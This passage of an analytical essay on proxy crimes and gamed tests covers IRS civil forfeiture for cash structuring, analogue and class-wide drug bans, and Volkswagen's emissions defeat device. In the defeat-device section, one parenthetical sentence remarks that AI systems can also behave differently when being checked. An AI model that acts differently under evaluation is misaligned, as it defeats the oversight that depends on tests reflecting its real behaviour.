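The government can also take structured money without convicting anyone, through *civil forfeiture*. Agents get a seizure warrant by showing a judge probable cause, and the government then needs to prove only that a violation is more likely than not. In fiscal years 2012 to 2015, criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) seized $130.6 million this way in 649 investigations where structuring was the main ground.

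TIGTA randomly sampled 306 of the 431 investigations in its data for 2012 to 2014. It dropped five that did not belong in the sample and set aside 23 whose files did not show where the money came from. It then read the warrants, interview records and court papers in the other 278 for signs of a crime other than structuring.

| What the files showed | Investigations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal source or other illegal activity | 26 | 9% |
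| No illegal source, but a tax violation | 21 | 8% |
| Neither | 231 | 83% |

In 252 of the 278 cases (91%), there was no evidence that the money came from or was involved in crime, apart from the 21 tax violations. Of the 252 cases, 210 involved cash-heavy businesses such as shops, restaurants and petrol stations. The government kept $17.1 million from the owners in the bottom row.

Agents relied mostly on the pattern of transactions. Of 235 investigations with usable warrant papers, 209 listed transactions between $9,000 and $10,000, and 203 listed transactions on consecutive days. But 68 also listed transactions above $10,000, which someone trying to avoid reports would be unlikely to make. The papers included an interview with the owner from before the seizure in only six investigations.

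Later interviews suggest that the first inference, from pattern to purpose, was much more reliable than the second. Of 229 owners, 141 said they knew about some kind of form and had deliberately stayed under $10,000. Most of them apparently had no other crime to hide. Some owners wanted to avoid paperwork, and others mentioned bank fees or personal safety. Fifty-four owners gave explanations that TIGTA considered reasonable, such as an insurance policy that limited how much cash they could handle. In 43 of these cases, TIGTA found no evidence that agents had taken the explanation into account.

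The 91% figure does not measure how many people who structure deposits are honest. The sample contained only seizures based mainly on structuring, and agents who could prove drug dealing would often have had other grounds for seizure. Investigators generally did not refer these cases for a tax audit, so untaxed income could easily have gone unnoticed. TIGTA thought the pattern in many cases might indicate tax avoidance, and 39 owners admitted wanting to keep their transactions from the government. Still, if structuring were a good sign of serious crime, investigators who had already seized the money should have found such crime in more than one case in eleven.

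Part of the explanation may be that the seizures were easy. Some federal prosecutors' offices encouraged "quick hits", in which agents seized the money soon after spotting the pattern and then negotiated a settlement. Only one of the 252 owners contested the seizure until a judge ruled, and she won because the government had missed a deadline. State and local agencies that helped could ask for a share of the proceeds, and by September 2015 they had approval for $24.6 million of the $57.5 million forfeited. An agency that gets money from each seizure has little reason to care whether the owner is a drug dealer, though the review did not establish that this influenced anyone's choice of cases.

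Adaptation may also have made the pattern less informative. A careful launderer can read the statute and avoid a string of $9,500 deposits, perhaps by mixing the money with a real business's takings. A shopkeeper who has heard only part of the rule from a teller has no reason to be so careful. If many launderers have changed methods, agents who look for the pattern will mostly find shopkeepers. Nobody has measured this in the seizure files, and agents choosing the easiest targets would produce the same figures.

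### The limits of 2014 and 2019

In October 2014 the IRS announced that it would stop seizing lawfully earned money for structuring alone, unless there were exceptional circumstances. The Department of Justice adopted a similar policy the following March. Investigations with civil structuring seizures fell from 241 in fiscal 2012 to 171 in fiscal 2014, and then to 22 in fiscal 2015. The IRS sent about 1,861 letters to people whose money it might have taken, inviting them to ask for it back, and had received 454 petitions by the time of the review.

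Richard Weber, the head of IRS criminal investigation, replied to the inspectors that the programme had never broken the law, because the law did not distinguish between legal and illegal sources (Accounting Today, *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*). Weber was right about the statute, but Congress changed it in 2019. Section 1201 of the *Taxpayer First Act* allows the IRS to seize money for structuring only if it came from an illegal source or if the owner structured it to conceal some other offence. The agency must try to notify the owners within 30 days. If an owner asks for a hearing in time, the IRS must return the money unless a court finds probable cause to believe that the money was structured and that one of those two conditions holds. Reason's *New Law Stops IRS From Stealing People's Money* describes the change as writing the 2014 policy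 into law.

Congress thus required investigators to again produce some evidence of the target behaviour for these seizures, a step the structuring offence had let them skip. The standard is probable cause, which is far lower than the standard for a criminal conviction. The section applies only to seizures by the IRS. It does not change the offence, so a shopkeeper who splits lawful takings to avoid a report can still be prosecuted.

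### Whether to punish a proxy at all

Critics of proxy crimes object to the offences themselves as well as to careless enforcement. Bystranowski and Mungan summarise the legal philosopher Michael Moore's argument that the legislature faces a dilemma. If splitting deposits made it practically certain that someone was laundering money, prosecutors could use it as evidence of laundering and would not need a separate offence. If it is weaker evidence than that, the separate offence lets the state punish people it suspects of laundering without proving it beyond reasonable doubt. Given the seizure figures, the second case clearly applies to structuring.

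Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan, two legal theorists who also hold that punishment must be deserved, reject most proxy crimes for related reasons. They accept some over-inclusive rules, such as speed limits, as guidance for people who might misjudge a danger. They do not think easier proof or earlier arrests can justify punishing harmless conduct. A shopkeeper who makes two small deposits has not misjudged any danger, so the argument for speed limits does not apply.

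One reply is that structuring is wrong in itself. Blackmun's dissent suggests this view, since he thought the government was entitled to the information. If everyone benefits from a system that catches launderers, and the system works only if people let banks report large deposits, then a person who avoids the report leaves others to carry a burden that everyone should share. This argument depends on whether citizens owe the state information about lawful business. Even if they do, the wrong seems slight, and might justify a modest fine but hardly the loss of a shop's whole bank account.

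People who judge punishment by its consequences can accept proxy crimes more easily. As Bystranowski explains in *Retributivism, Consequentialism, and the Risk of Punishing the Innocent* (2017), they see the standard of proof as a balance between deterring harm and discouraging harmless activity, and the right balance may differ between crimes. A model by the legal economist Louis Kaplow implies that a stricter standard of proof can increase the number of innocent people convicted. Suppose that under a loose standard only 100 honest shopkeepers dare to make frequent small deposits, and courts wrongly convict 10 of them. Under a stricter standard the rate of wrongful conviction falls from 10% to 4%, but 400 honest shopkeepers feel safe enough to make the deposits, so courts convict 16. Many people who believe punishment must be deserved would still object to convicting a particular person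 despite real doubt, whatever happens to the total.

Bystranowski and Mungan turn the balance into a formula. A proxy crime is worth having if some level of punishment, $s$, makes its net benefit, $D$, positive:

$$D = \gamma H(0) - \gamma(1-p)H(s) - (1-\gamma)B(s) - (\sigma s + k)\,[\gamma c(s) + (1-\gamma)b(s)]$$

Here $\gamma$ is the share of people who are potential offenders, and $H(s)$ is the average harm they attempt when the punishment is $s$, so $H(0)$ is the harm without the proxy crime. The proxy crime lets the police step in early and prevent a fraction $p$ of the attempted harm. $B(s)$ is the value of the harmless conduct that everyone else gives up. Punishing one person costs $\sigma s + k$, where $\sigma s$ grows with the punishment and $k$ is fixed. The state punishes a fraction $c(s)$ of potential offenders and $b(s)$ of everyone else.

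For structuring, $p$ is probably close to zero, since people usually split their cash after the crime that earned it. $B(s)$ may be small as well, because a shopkeeper who knows the law can deposit everything at once and let the bank file its report. The last term looks worse. The review found 231 seizure cases without another offence and 47 with one, so if seizures count as punishment, most of it fell on people the law was not aimed at. This can happen even if each offender is more likely to be caught than each honest person, as long as offenders make up less than about 17% (47 out of 278) of the people concerned.

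The offence could still be worthwhile if it prevented enough serious crime, which depends on how far $H(s)$ lies below $H(0)$. The seizure review contains no estimate of this difference, or of how many launderers stopped splitting deposits and instead stored the cash or moved it through a business.

### How a defence would work for a shopkeeper

Bystranowski and Mungan propose keeping some proxy crimes but adding an *affirmative defence*, which lets an accused person avoid conviction by showing that the harm the law is meant to prevent is absent. Their example is an official who accepts a gift and shows that the giver got nothing in return. The same approach can apply to structuring.

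Suppose a grocer takes $14,000 in cash a week and deposits $7,000 on Tuesdays and Fridays so that the bank won't file a report. The prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the grocer split the money, knew about the reports and meant to prevent them. Today that is enough for a conviction. The defence would let the grocer use till records, supplier invoices and tax returns to show that the $14,000 came from selling groceries and that the shop had declared it. If the evidence met the required standard, the court would acquit.

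The legislature would set that standard of proof. At the most lenient, the grocer would need only to raise a reasonable doubt about whether the money was hiding another crime. If nobody produced any evidence, the grocer would still be convicted, which would not happen if the prosecutor had to prove the other crime. Bystranowski and Mungan think it is useful to put this burden on the accused, who can usually get the facts much more easily than the prosecutor. A middle standard would require the grocer to show that an innocent source is more likely than not. Even if the grocer had to prove it beyond reasonable doubt, a few honest people with excellent records would escape conviction, but very few criminals would.

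American courts have sometimes objected to laws that make the accused disprove part of a crime. But in 1977 the Supreme Court allowed New York to make murder defendants who claimed extreme emotional disturbance prove it, because the state had framed it as a defence and not as part of the offence. A defence to structuring would probably have to be framed the same way.

The defence would depend on where a person's money came from, which fits the purpose of the law better than the *Ratzlaf* test did. That test protected anyone who did not know structuring was illegal, including a drug dealer, but not an honest grocer who had read the statute. But a defence at trial would have helped few of the owners in the seizure review, because almost all of them settled or gave up long before a judge ruled. The hearing introduced in 2019 does more for owners like them, because it comes early and the government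 has to produce the evidence.

Shopkeepers with poor records would still be in trouble, and small cash businesses are probably the most likely to keep poor records. Launderers would also adapt. One who owned a laundrette could bring till records to court, but he would have to ring up washes that never happened to make the records match his deposits, and pay tax on those false sales.

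## New drugs designed to fall outside the banned list

Most drug laws apply to a list of substances, so a drug maker can avoid them by changing the product. In the United States, the Controlled Substances Act sorts drugs into five schedules. The strictest, Schedule I, covers drugs such as heroin and LSD that the government considers open to abuse and without accepted medical use. The law is meant to stop the sale of drugs that injure or kill people, but a prosecutor doesn't have to prove that a particular substance would have hurt anyone. A laboratory identifies the substance, and the court checks whether it is on the list.

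Chemical identity works well as a proxy while the drugs on sale stay the same. But buyers pay for an effect, and different substances can have much the same effect. A maker who switches to an unlisted drug can keep its customers, so it may lose little by giving up the listed one. The government then has to start the listing process again for the new drug. *Synthetic Opioids* (2021), a review by the U.S. Government Accountability Office, reports that Drug Enforcement Administration officials said even an emergency listing typically took over a year, and that more new drugs would appear in the meantime.

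At the end of 2025, the European Union Drugs Agency (EUDA) was monitoring 1,050 "new psychoactive substances", a loose term for recent drugs that mostly imitate older ones. Fifty of them had first appeared in Europe that year. EUDA's *European Drug Report 2026* (2026) attributes the continued appearance of new substances to makers who design them to get around legal controls.

Governments have tried to cover new drugs in advance by banning whole chemical families, anything similar to a listed drug, or anything that affects the mind.

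### The American analogue law of 1986

The Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act requires courts to treat an unlisted substance as a Schedule I drug if it is an "analogue" of a drug in Schedule I or II and the seller intends people to consume it. To show that a substance is an analogue, the prosecutor must prove that its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of the listed drug. The prosecutor must also prove either that its effect on the nervous system is substantially similar or stronger, or that the seller claimed or intended it to be.

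Some sellers responded by labelling their products, as in *McFadden v. United States*, a 2015 Supreme Court case. Stephen McFadden had supplied a video shop in Virginia with "bath salts", powders that he compared to cocaine and crystal meth. His labels often used the statute's wording and stated that the contents were "not for human consumption". Such labels cost almost nothing, but they didn't stop a jury from convicting him on all nine counts.

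The Supreme Court set aside the appeal court's judgment for a different reason. The trial judge had not fully explained to the jury that prosecutors had to show either that McFadden knew the substances were controlled or that he knew the features that made them analogues. The Court sent the case back for the appeal court to decide whether the mistake mattered.

Similarity is also hard to prove. Prosecutors told GAO that trials became a "battle of the experts", in which each side brought chemists and pharmacologists and the jury had to choose between them. No test could settle the question, because it would be unethical to give people an unknown drug to see its effects. Different juries could therefore disagree about whether the same substance was an analogue. Several prosecutors' offices said they avoided the analogue law when they could and instead brought charges over a listed drug found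 in the same case. This option was often available, since at least 143 of the 194 fentanyl analogue cases reported in fiscal 2019 involved a Schedule I drug.

The analogue law covers many more drugs than a list does, but it loses much of a list's convenience.

### Banning the fentanyl family

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid that hospitals use for severe pain, and it is 50 to 100 times as potent as morphine. In February 2018 the DEA placed in Schedule I every unlisted substance that differs from fentanyl in one or more of five specified ways. The order was temporary, but Congress made it permanent in July 2025. Prosecutors do not have to prove a substance's effects, only that it fits the definition. To avoid the ban, a maker has to design a drug outside the fentanyl family.

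The figures GAO collected on the first two years or so look impressive at first:

| Measure | Before the order | After the order |
|---|---|---|
| Police laboratory reports of fentanyl analogues not listed by name | 7,058 (2016 and 2017) | 787 (2018 and 2019) |
| Reports of all fentanyl analogues and related compounds | 28,464 (2016 and 2017) | 43,967 (2018 and 2019) |
| New fentanyl analogues identified | 26 (January 2016 to January 2018) | 12 (February 2018 to July 2020) |

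The 89% fall in the top row is largely due to relabelling. Shortly before the order, the DEA listed 11 analogues by name, which removed them from the count. Laboratories reported those 11 another 5,065 times in 2018 and 2019. Adding them back gives 5,852 reports, a fall of about 17%.

The bottom row is better evidence. New analogues appeared about once a month before the order and about once every two and a half months after it. The later ones were also rare. One analogue from the earlier period produced 2,149 reports in 2016 and 2017, more than four times as many as all 12 later ones combined. DEA officials gave most of the credit to the order. But GAO did not try to establish the cause, and China, then a major source of these drugs, also banned the same family in May 2019.

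Overdoses involving synthetic opioids killed more than 50,000 Americans in the year to July 2020, and Human Rights Watch (2021) pointed out that such deaths had continued to rise steeply under the family ban. That is a fair objection to calling the ban a solution to the overdose crisis, but it is weak evidence about whether the ban discouraged new fentanyl analogues. Fentanyl itself was already a controlled drug, and the order did not apply to it. Traffickers could still sell fentanyl illegally, and many evidently did. Courts sentenced 895 people for trafficking fentanyl in fiscal 2019 and 3,639 in fiscal 2024, compared with 126 and 348 for fentanyl analogues, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)*.

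The family ban also covers substances that may be harmless or useful. The class includes thousands of chemicals, and nobody knows what many of them do. Researchers told GAO that Schedule I paperwork discourages research on them. One gave the example of naloxone, the standard antidote to an opioid overdose, which is similar in structure to controlled drugs. The DEA replied that it had approved all 28 researchers who applied to study the class, but that figure leaves out anyone deterred from applying.

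Critics also think the definition is too narrow. The Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) explains that the definition can miss dangerous opioids that are chemically unrelated to fentanyl.

### Nitazenes and orphines

Nitazenes are one such family. Since 2019 they have largely replaced fentanyl derivatives among the new opioids reaching Europe, and at least 21 EU countries have reported one. Many arrive in fake medicines. European authorities found 380 tablets containing nitazenes in 2022, about 23,000 in 2023 and more than 50,000 in 2024. In England and Wales, deaths linked to nitazenes almost quadrupled between 2023 and 2024, when they reached 195, as Reuters reported in June 2026.

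China first listed some nitazenes by name and then banned the whole family from 1 July 2025. Shan Yehua, a senior Chinese drug control official, explained that substitutes had appeared for substances listed only a year earlier (Wang, 2025, *China to regulate all nitazene-related substances*). In *Rapid drug market shifts create new risks and challenge Europe's preparedness*, its summary of the 2025 findings, the European drugs agency EUDA had already warned that China's listing of ten nitazenes might push makers towards new versions or other families. It mentioned the *orphines*, another group of potent opioids.

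Reports of orphines then increased, and EUDA considers China's ban on the nitazene family the likely reason. Between June 2024 and January 2026, five EU countries reported 18 deaths in which tests confirmed exposure to an orphine. In the United States, the White House drug office linked one orphine, cychlorphine, to at least 55 deaths (Turner, *ONDCP warns of Opioid cychlorphine linked to 55 deaths*, 2026). By December, Moens's *Beyond Nitazenes* (2026) put the number of deaths from the new generation of opioids in the US and Europe in the hundreds. China banned the whole orphine family from 1 October 2026 (Xinhua, *China tightens control over orphine-related substances*, 2026), 15 months after the nitazene ban.

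This sequence is the strongest support for the view that banning a family of drugs pushes the market from one drug to the next. But China's ban on the nitazene family could not have started the switch to orphines, though it may have sped it up, because European police had already seized more than 5 kilograms of orphine powder in 2024, before the ban. Some of the rise in recorded deaths may also come from laboratories learning what to test for.

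Other evidence, much of it in the same European report, is more favourable. EUDA cites preliminary signs that the Chinese ban may substantially reduce the supply of nitazenes to Europe. In an earlier case, in July 2021, China banned the whole family of synthetic cannabinoids, which imitate cannabis and are often far stronger. Supplies to Europe then shrank, and the leading products became much harder to find. EUDA also credits legal controls in Europe and in source countries with reducing the number of new substances that appear each year, especially in the families those controls target.

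That success only partly lasted. Makers seem to have moved some production of synthetic cannabinoids to Europe, and in 2024 Dutch authorities seized over 107 kilograms of one that had become scarce after the ban. Other sellers turned to "semi-synthetic" cannabinoids, modified forms of compounds in the cannabis plant. These first appeared in Europe in 2022, and by the end of 2025 EUDA knew of 40. When the best-known, HHC, came under international control in December 2025, replacements were already available. Something similar may be happening with nitazenes, since drug cartels were producing them by November 2026, according to CBS News' *The $10 synthetic opioid, that few have ever heard of, killed him*.

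These readings are compatible. A ban can make the drug family it names less common while buyers and sellers move to another. There is fairly good evidence for the first effect, but it is much harder to say whether fewer people die, because that depends on how dangerous the replacement is and on what dealers would have sold without the ban. The number of new substances is a poor guide, since fewer now appear each year, yet EU countries reported a record 55 tonnes of new psychoactive substances in 2024. Five substances made up almost 90% of that weight.

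### Banning by effect on the mind

The United Kingdom tried to end the sequence. In 2015, when high-street "head shops" openly sold unlisted drugs as "legal highs", the policing minister, Mike Penning, promised that a new law would "put an end to the game of cat and mouse" between makers and legislators. Left Foot Forward's *Remember ministers said a blanket ban on anything psychoactive* (2018) later quoted this promise to criticise the government.

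The Psychoactive Substances Act took effect on 26 May 2016. It bans producing, supplying, importing or exporting any substance for human consumption if it can affect a person's "mental functioning or emotional state" by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. The maximum sentence is seven years. Possession for personal use is legal except in prison.

The Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 defines the drugs it covers by their effect on the mind, which makers of recreational drugs cannot remove because nobody would buy the drugs without it. Just as a ban on gratuities catches innocent gifts as well as bribes, this definition covers many substances that the Act is not meant to ban. The Act therefore exempts alcohol, nicotine and tobacco, caffeine, food and medicinal products, along with activities such as health care and research. It also exempts drugs already banned under the Misuse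 of Drugs Act 1971, an older law that works from a list and carries heavier penalties.

Under the older law, a substance is legal until somebody lists it. The 2016 Act instead bans the sale of any psychoactive substance not covered by these exemptions, so a new molecule no longer gives its maker a period of legal sales. But the exemptions reflect custom and existing regulation more than harm. Alcohol is exempt even though it kills many people, while a company that invented a safer substitute would probably need a change in the law before it could sell any.

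The exemptions seem to have worked. The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018), which the Act required, reported no known evidence that the law had hurt trade in exempt products, and the government had not needed to amend the list. This counts against the strongest version of the claim about remaining correlates. A society could not reasonably ban everything that affects the mind, but it could ban the feature and list the exceptions it cared about, because they were few and already well known. It is harder to see how a community could ban confident answers and list the exceptions in the same way.

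#### Disputes in court

A prosecutor still has to prove that a substance is psychoactive. The Home Office arranged *in vitro* tests, which are done outside a living body, and gave the police the results and expert statements. If a compound was untested, the police had to decide whether to commission tests before they could prosecute. These tests are another proxy, since they stand in for what the drug does to a person. Defendants in several cases involving synthetic cannabinoids argued that the tests weren't good enough evidence, but the Crown Courts found that the drugs fell under the Act.

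Nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, is a medical anaesthetic that people also inhale for fun, and some defendants argued that it was exempt as a medicinal product. In *R v Chapman* (2017), the Court of Appeal held that courts must decide this case by case. Canisters that were not made for medical use, and that the seller intended for recreation, were not medicinal products. The same gas can therefore be exempt in a hospital and illegal to sell at a festival, so for this substance the law depends on purpose as well as effect. Other defendants argued that nitrous oxide was not psychoactive as the Act defines it, but the Court of Appeal rejected that argument in *R v Rochester* (2018).

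#### What the Home Office review found

The Act had the most effect on open sales of new psychoactive substances. Six months after it took effect, police forces had identified 332 shops that no longer sold them and 31 head shops that had closed. Most British websites that sold the drugs had removed them or shut down before the start date. Prices seem to have risen and availability to have fallen. Use among adults dropped considerably, mainly among people aged 16 to 24, and the reviewers thought the Act might be largely responsible.

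Much of the remaining trade moved to street dealers, particularly for synthetic cannabinoids. The review found no clear change in use among children under 16 or in the use of nitrous oxide. In prisons, use continued and in some cases increased, even though prisons are the only place where the Act makes possession a crime. Use among homeless and other vulnerable people fell sharply in some regions but not in others, and interviews suggested that some had gone back to older drugs. The drugs also became more potent, although this was happening worldwide.

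Deaths linked to these substances fell in England and Wales and rose significantly in Scotland. The Act applied equally in all three countries, so it can hardly explain the difference by itself.

The Home Office concluded that the Act had achieved most of its main aims, but was cautious about what had caused the changes. There was no comparison group, because the ban applied to the whole country at once. The government also moved a large group of synthetic cannabinoids to the older Act in December 2016, seven months after the new one began. Some of the shops might have closed anyway. In Scotland, a police operation in October 2015 had almost ended the retail trade before the Act existed, and researchers linked it to a fall in hospital cases in Edinburgh. Authorities in Northern Ireland got the same result with shops by using ordinary consumer protection rules. *The United Kingdom's Psychoactive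 Substances Act 2016* (Humphries, 2022), a later review, was more critical and described a gap between politically convenient legislation and real reductions in harm.

Forensic samples, though few, showed that new substances were still arriving. The review suggested two reasons. Makers sell worldwide, so they still gain by avoiding other countries' lists. And even in Britain, a dealer faces a lighter penalty for an unlisted drug than for a listed one.

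The government also continued to list drugs one by one, and the two laws sometimes conflicted. In December 2016 its expert advisers recommended an emergency listing for a synthetic opioid and several tranquillisers. The minister refused because emergency listings carry no possession offence, so one would have made it legal to possess these drugs in prison. The government permanently listed the opioid and 16 tranquillisers the following June.

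Nitazenes show how little a ban based on a drug's effects can do when the trade is already illegal. The 2016 Act made it illegal to sell any new nitazene for recreation in Britain from the day it first appeared, but deaths still rose steeply. A dealer who already sells heroin doesn't need a legal substitute, but may favour a potent opioid for other reasons, such as being able to smuggle it more easily in small packets.

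American legislators have considered a narrower ban of the same type. A 2019 bill, the Modernizing Drug Enforcement Act, would have placed in Schedule I any drug that acts on the body the way morphine does, whatever its chemical family. Such a rule could cover fentanyl derivatives, nitazenes and orphines without naming them. But it would also cover morphine, so Congress would have to decide which opioids doctors could still use.

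## Diesel cars that passed the laboratory test

A carmaker can pass an emissions test by changing only how the engine runs during the test, as Volkswagen did for years, whereas a drug maker has to change the drug itself to get around a list.

Regulators want cars to pollute less on the road. But a cold morning, a steep hill or an impatient driver can greatly increase a car's emissions, so a maker could always blame a bad result on the trip. Regulators therefore chose a fixed laboratory test, in which a technician drives the car on rollers, following a published schedule of speeds, while instruments analyse the exhaust. The New European Driving Cycle, which Europe began to replace in 2017, took about 20 minutes and covered 11 kilometres, and the car stood still for about a quarter of the time. Any laboratory that repeats such a test should get roughly the same result, which makes it fair to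 competing makers.

It also makes the test easy to recognise. Nobody turns the steering wheel, and the speed follows one of a few known patterns for a known length of time. The engine's computer already receives most of this information for other purposes, so a carmaker needs only extra software to detect a test.

### How Volkswagen's software came to light

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help to form smog. A car can remove them with a trap that stores them or with a system that injects urea into the exhaust. Both have a cost, since the trap needs extra fuel to clean itself and the urea tank needs refilling. Volkswagen's software, as EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* describes it, turned the emissions controls fully on only during a test. In normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit. The law calls such software a "defeat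 device" and bans it. (AI systems can also behave differently when someone is checking.)

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)'s own programme for checking cars already in use had not found the problem. It was discovered through a small project in which the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, hired engineers at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on the road. Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the engineers, put the funding at about $69,387 and wrote that serendipity played a major role.

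*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes road tests of a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. The team fitted the cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them over set routes in California. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). Both Volkswagens had passed the test in a California regulator's laboratory. The BMW mostly stayed near or below the limit on the road too, so it was already possible to build a diesel that was clean in ordinary use.

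Volkswagen first blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update, but new tests by the California regulator showed little improvement. In September 2015 the company admitted that the cars had a second engine calibration meant to run only during certification tests. The EPA issued a notice of violation on 18 September. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that the notice covered roughly 482,000 cars sold in the United States since 2008. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software with the second calibration.

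Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017. By 2025 the scandal had cost it more than $33 billion, according to Ara's *Four former Volkswagen executives sentenced in Germany for Dieselgate* (2025). That May, a court in Braunschweig convicted four former managers of fraud. The former head of diesel development received the longest sentence, four and a half years in prison. The manager who had run drive train electronics got two years and seven months, and the other two received suspended sentences, as Euronews' *German court convicts four ex-Volkswagen managers of fraud in emissions scandal* (2025) reports. Litigation continues, and in October 2026 a court in Celle overturned the shareholders' approval of a settlement with Rupert Stadler, the former head of Audi. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Dieselskandal* (2026) puts the damage attributed to Stadler at about €300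 million, of which he was to pay €4.1 million.

If a carmaker expects to escape detection, a defeat device costs it almost nothing. Penalties raised that cost only after someone had measured the cars outside the laboratory.

### Lawful preparation for the test

A car without illegal software can also do much better in the laboratory than on the road. Under the old European rules, a manufacturer could test a light version of the car without optional equipment, start with a fully charged battery and run the test near the warm end of the permitted temperature range. It could then declare a carbon dioxide figure up to 4% below the one measured. Engineers could also design for the test cycle. For example, a system that switches the engine off when the car stops saves more fuel in a test with long stops than in mainly motorway driving.

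Carmakers could exploit even the change to a better test. The campaign group Transport & Environment warned in *Ending the cheating and collusion* that makers planned to run both the old and the new test on the same cars, aiming for a low result on the old test, which counted towards their 2020 targets, and a high result on the new one, which would set the starting point for their 2025 targets. Raising the new figure by 10 grams per kilometre would have eliminated more than half of the fuel savings expected from the rules up to 2025. British banks had used much the same tactic when they built up deposits before a new corset.

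Switching and preparation are sometimes hard to tell apart. For example, emission controls that weaken in cold weather may protect the engine, or the maker may have chosen the temperature at which they weaken to suit the laboratory test. For European diesels built before on-road testing, the ICCT worked out how much nitrogen oxide a car should emit without a prohibited device and called anything well above that "suspicious". It found suspicious levels in 77% to 100% of tests and vehicle averages.

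In July 2026 the High Court in London ruled mostly in favour of Mercedes, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan. The judge found no evidence of cheat devices apart from a couple of small exceptions, according to Jervis in *Carmakers win Dieselgate 2.0*, although Gulf News' *Major carmakers escape most dieselgate claims in UK trial* says possible compensation for limited breaches is still under review. The ruling is compatible with high road emissions from many of the cars, because high emissions are only a proxy for illegal software and weak but lawful controls can also cause them. Even a perfectly enforced ban on defeat devices would therefore have left people breathing the exhaust from cars with weak but lawful controls.

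### The growing gap in carbon dioxide

Europe sets each carmaker a target for the average carbon dioxide emissions of its new cars and uses laboratory figures to check whether the maker has met it. For more than a decade the ICCT has compared these figures with fuel use on the road. The latest comparison, *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026), uses records for about 7.8 million cars from the fuel meters that every new combustion or hybrid car sold in the EU has had to carry since 2021. It also uses records for about 302,000 cars from a German website where drivers log their mileage and the fuel they buy.

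Real emissions were 4% above the official figure for cars registered in 2001 and around 37% above it for cars registered in 2016. A regulator could correct for a constant gap by multiplying every official figure by the same amount, but a growing gap means that part of the improvement in official figures exists only in the laboratory. If official figures had fallen by 30% over those years, emissions on the road would have fallen by only about 8%.

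The test that Europe phased in from September 2017 was more realistic. CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017) reported that ICCT researchers expected it to roughly halve the gap but warned of new loopholes. Both predictions proved fairly accurate. Earlier ICCT studies estimated from German drivers' records that the gap fell to about 8% for cars registered in 2018, then rose to 14% by 2022. Fuel meters show a larger gap of 18% in 2021 and 19% in 2023, probably in part because the drivers' records include few company cars.

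Díaz and colleagues also estimated how much new cars as a whole had improved between 2018 and 2023:

| New cars in Europe, 2018 to 2023 | Change in official CO2 | Estimated change on the road |
|---|---|---|
| All cars | −28% | −15% |
| Excluding zero-emission cars | −16% | −1% |

Cars with combustion engines therefore hardly improved on the road in five years, and the real reduction came from the spread of electric cars. Plug-in hybrids probably account for much of the difference in the second row, because their official figures are so low.

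### Who gains when firms game the rating

Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, find that buyers on balance gain from gaming, even though they pay for more fuel than the label indicated. They used records of fuel purchases by Dutch drivers to compare actual consumption with official ratings, and found that gaming increased sharply after European policy became stricter. They then simulated the car market under a wide range of assumptions to separate two effects on buyers.

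Suppose a maker can meet its target by spending €1,000 per car on a better engine or €100 per car on preparing for the test. If it prepares for the test, competition will push it to pass some of the €900 saving on to buyers through lower prices. But a buyer who trusts the rating may choose a car they would have rejected had they known its true fuel consumption. This mistake usually costs less than the saving, because the rating mostly changes the decisions of people who liked two cars about equally.

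In the simulations, buyers' loss from mistaken choices was about a tenth of the price effect across a significant range of assumptions. When there is no policy to comply with, gaming saves firms no compliance costs, and fooled buyers get no lower price to compensate them. Reynaert and Sallee also found that such a policy roughly triples what a single firm gains by gaming when all its competitors are honest. This gives each firm a strong reason to start gaming and makes it expensive to stay honest once others have started.

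These results depend on how much of their savings firms pass on to customers, and they don't count the climate damage, which falls on everyone. They suggest that a regulator cannot rely on customers to complain, because the driver of an overrated car may still have got a decent bargain.

### Testing on the road

From September 2017, Europe also required new diesel models to pass a nitrogen oxide test in ordinary traffic, with portable equipment attached to the exhaust. The trip takes about 90 minutes to two hours and includes town streets, country roads and motorways. The test still limits temperature, altitude and driving style, but traffic and the exact sequence of speeds differ every time.

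Road testing makes a defeat device far less useful. Software that recognises one laboratory cycle can leave the emission controls weak on every other drive, but if the test could resemble any normal trip, the software must keep the controls working on all of them, as the regulator wanted. A maker can still tune a car to the limits of the road test, and cold starts on short journeys or very hard acceleration may produce much higher emissions. However, the range of driving in which the car can pollute without the maker being caught is much smaller.

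Before the change, the ICCT (2014) had collected road measurements from 15 modern diesel cars over 97 trips, totalling more than 140 hours and 6,400 kilometres. Cars certified to Euro 6, Europe's newest standard, emitted on average about 560 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, around seven times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams. The new rule at first allowed 2.1 times the laboratory limit on a valid road trip (168 milligrams) and later 1.43 times (about 114 milligrams). These road limits are 70% and about 80% below the earlier average.

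These limits apply only during a test, and cars might still emit more when no equipment is attached. Roadside sensors can check this by shining a beam through the exhaust of passing cars, with no warning to the car or its maker. Measurements in European cities show that diesels approved under the new rule typically emit less than half as much nitrogen oxide as the Euro 6 diesels just before them. Some of that drop might have happened anyway, since the scandal put pressure on makers and exhaust technology was improving. But emissions on the road had stayed high for years while the laboratory limit became stricter, so the change of test probably caused much of the drop.

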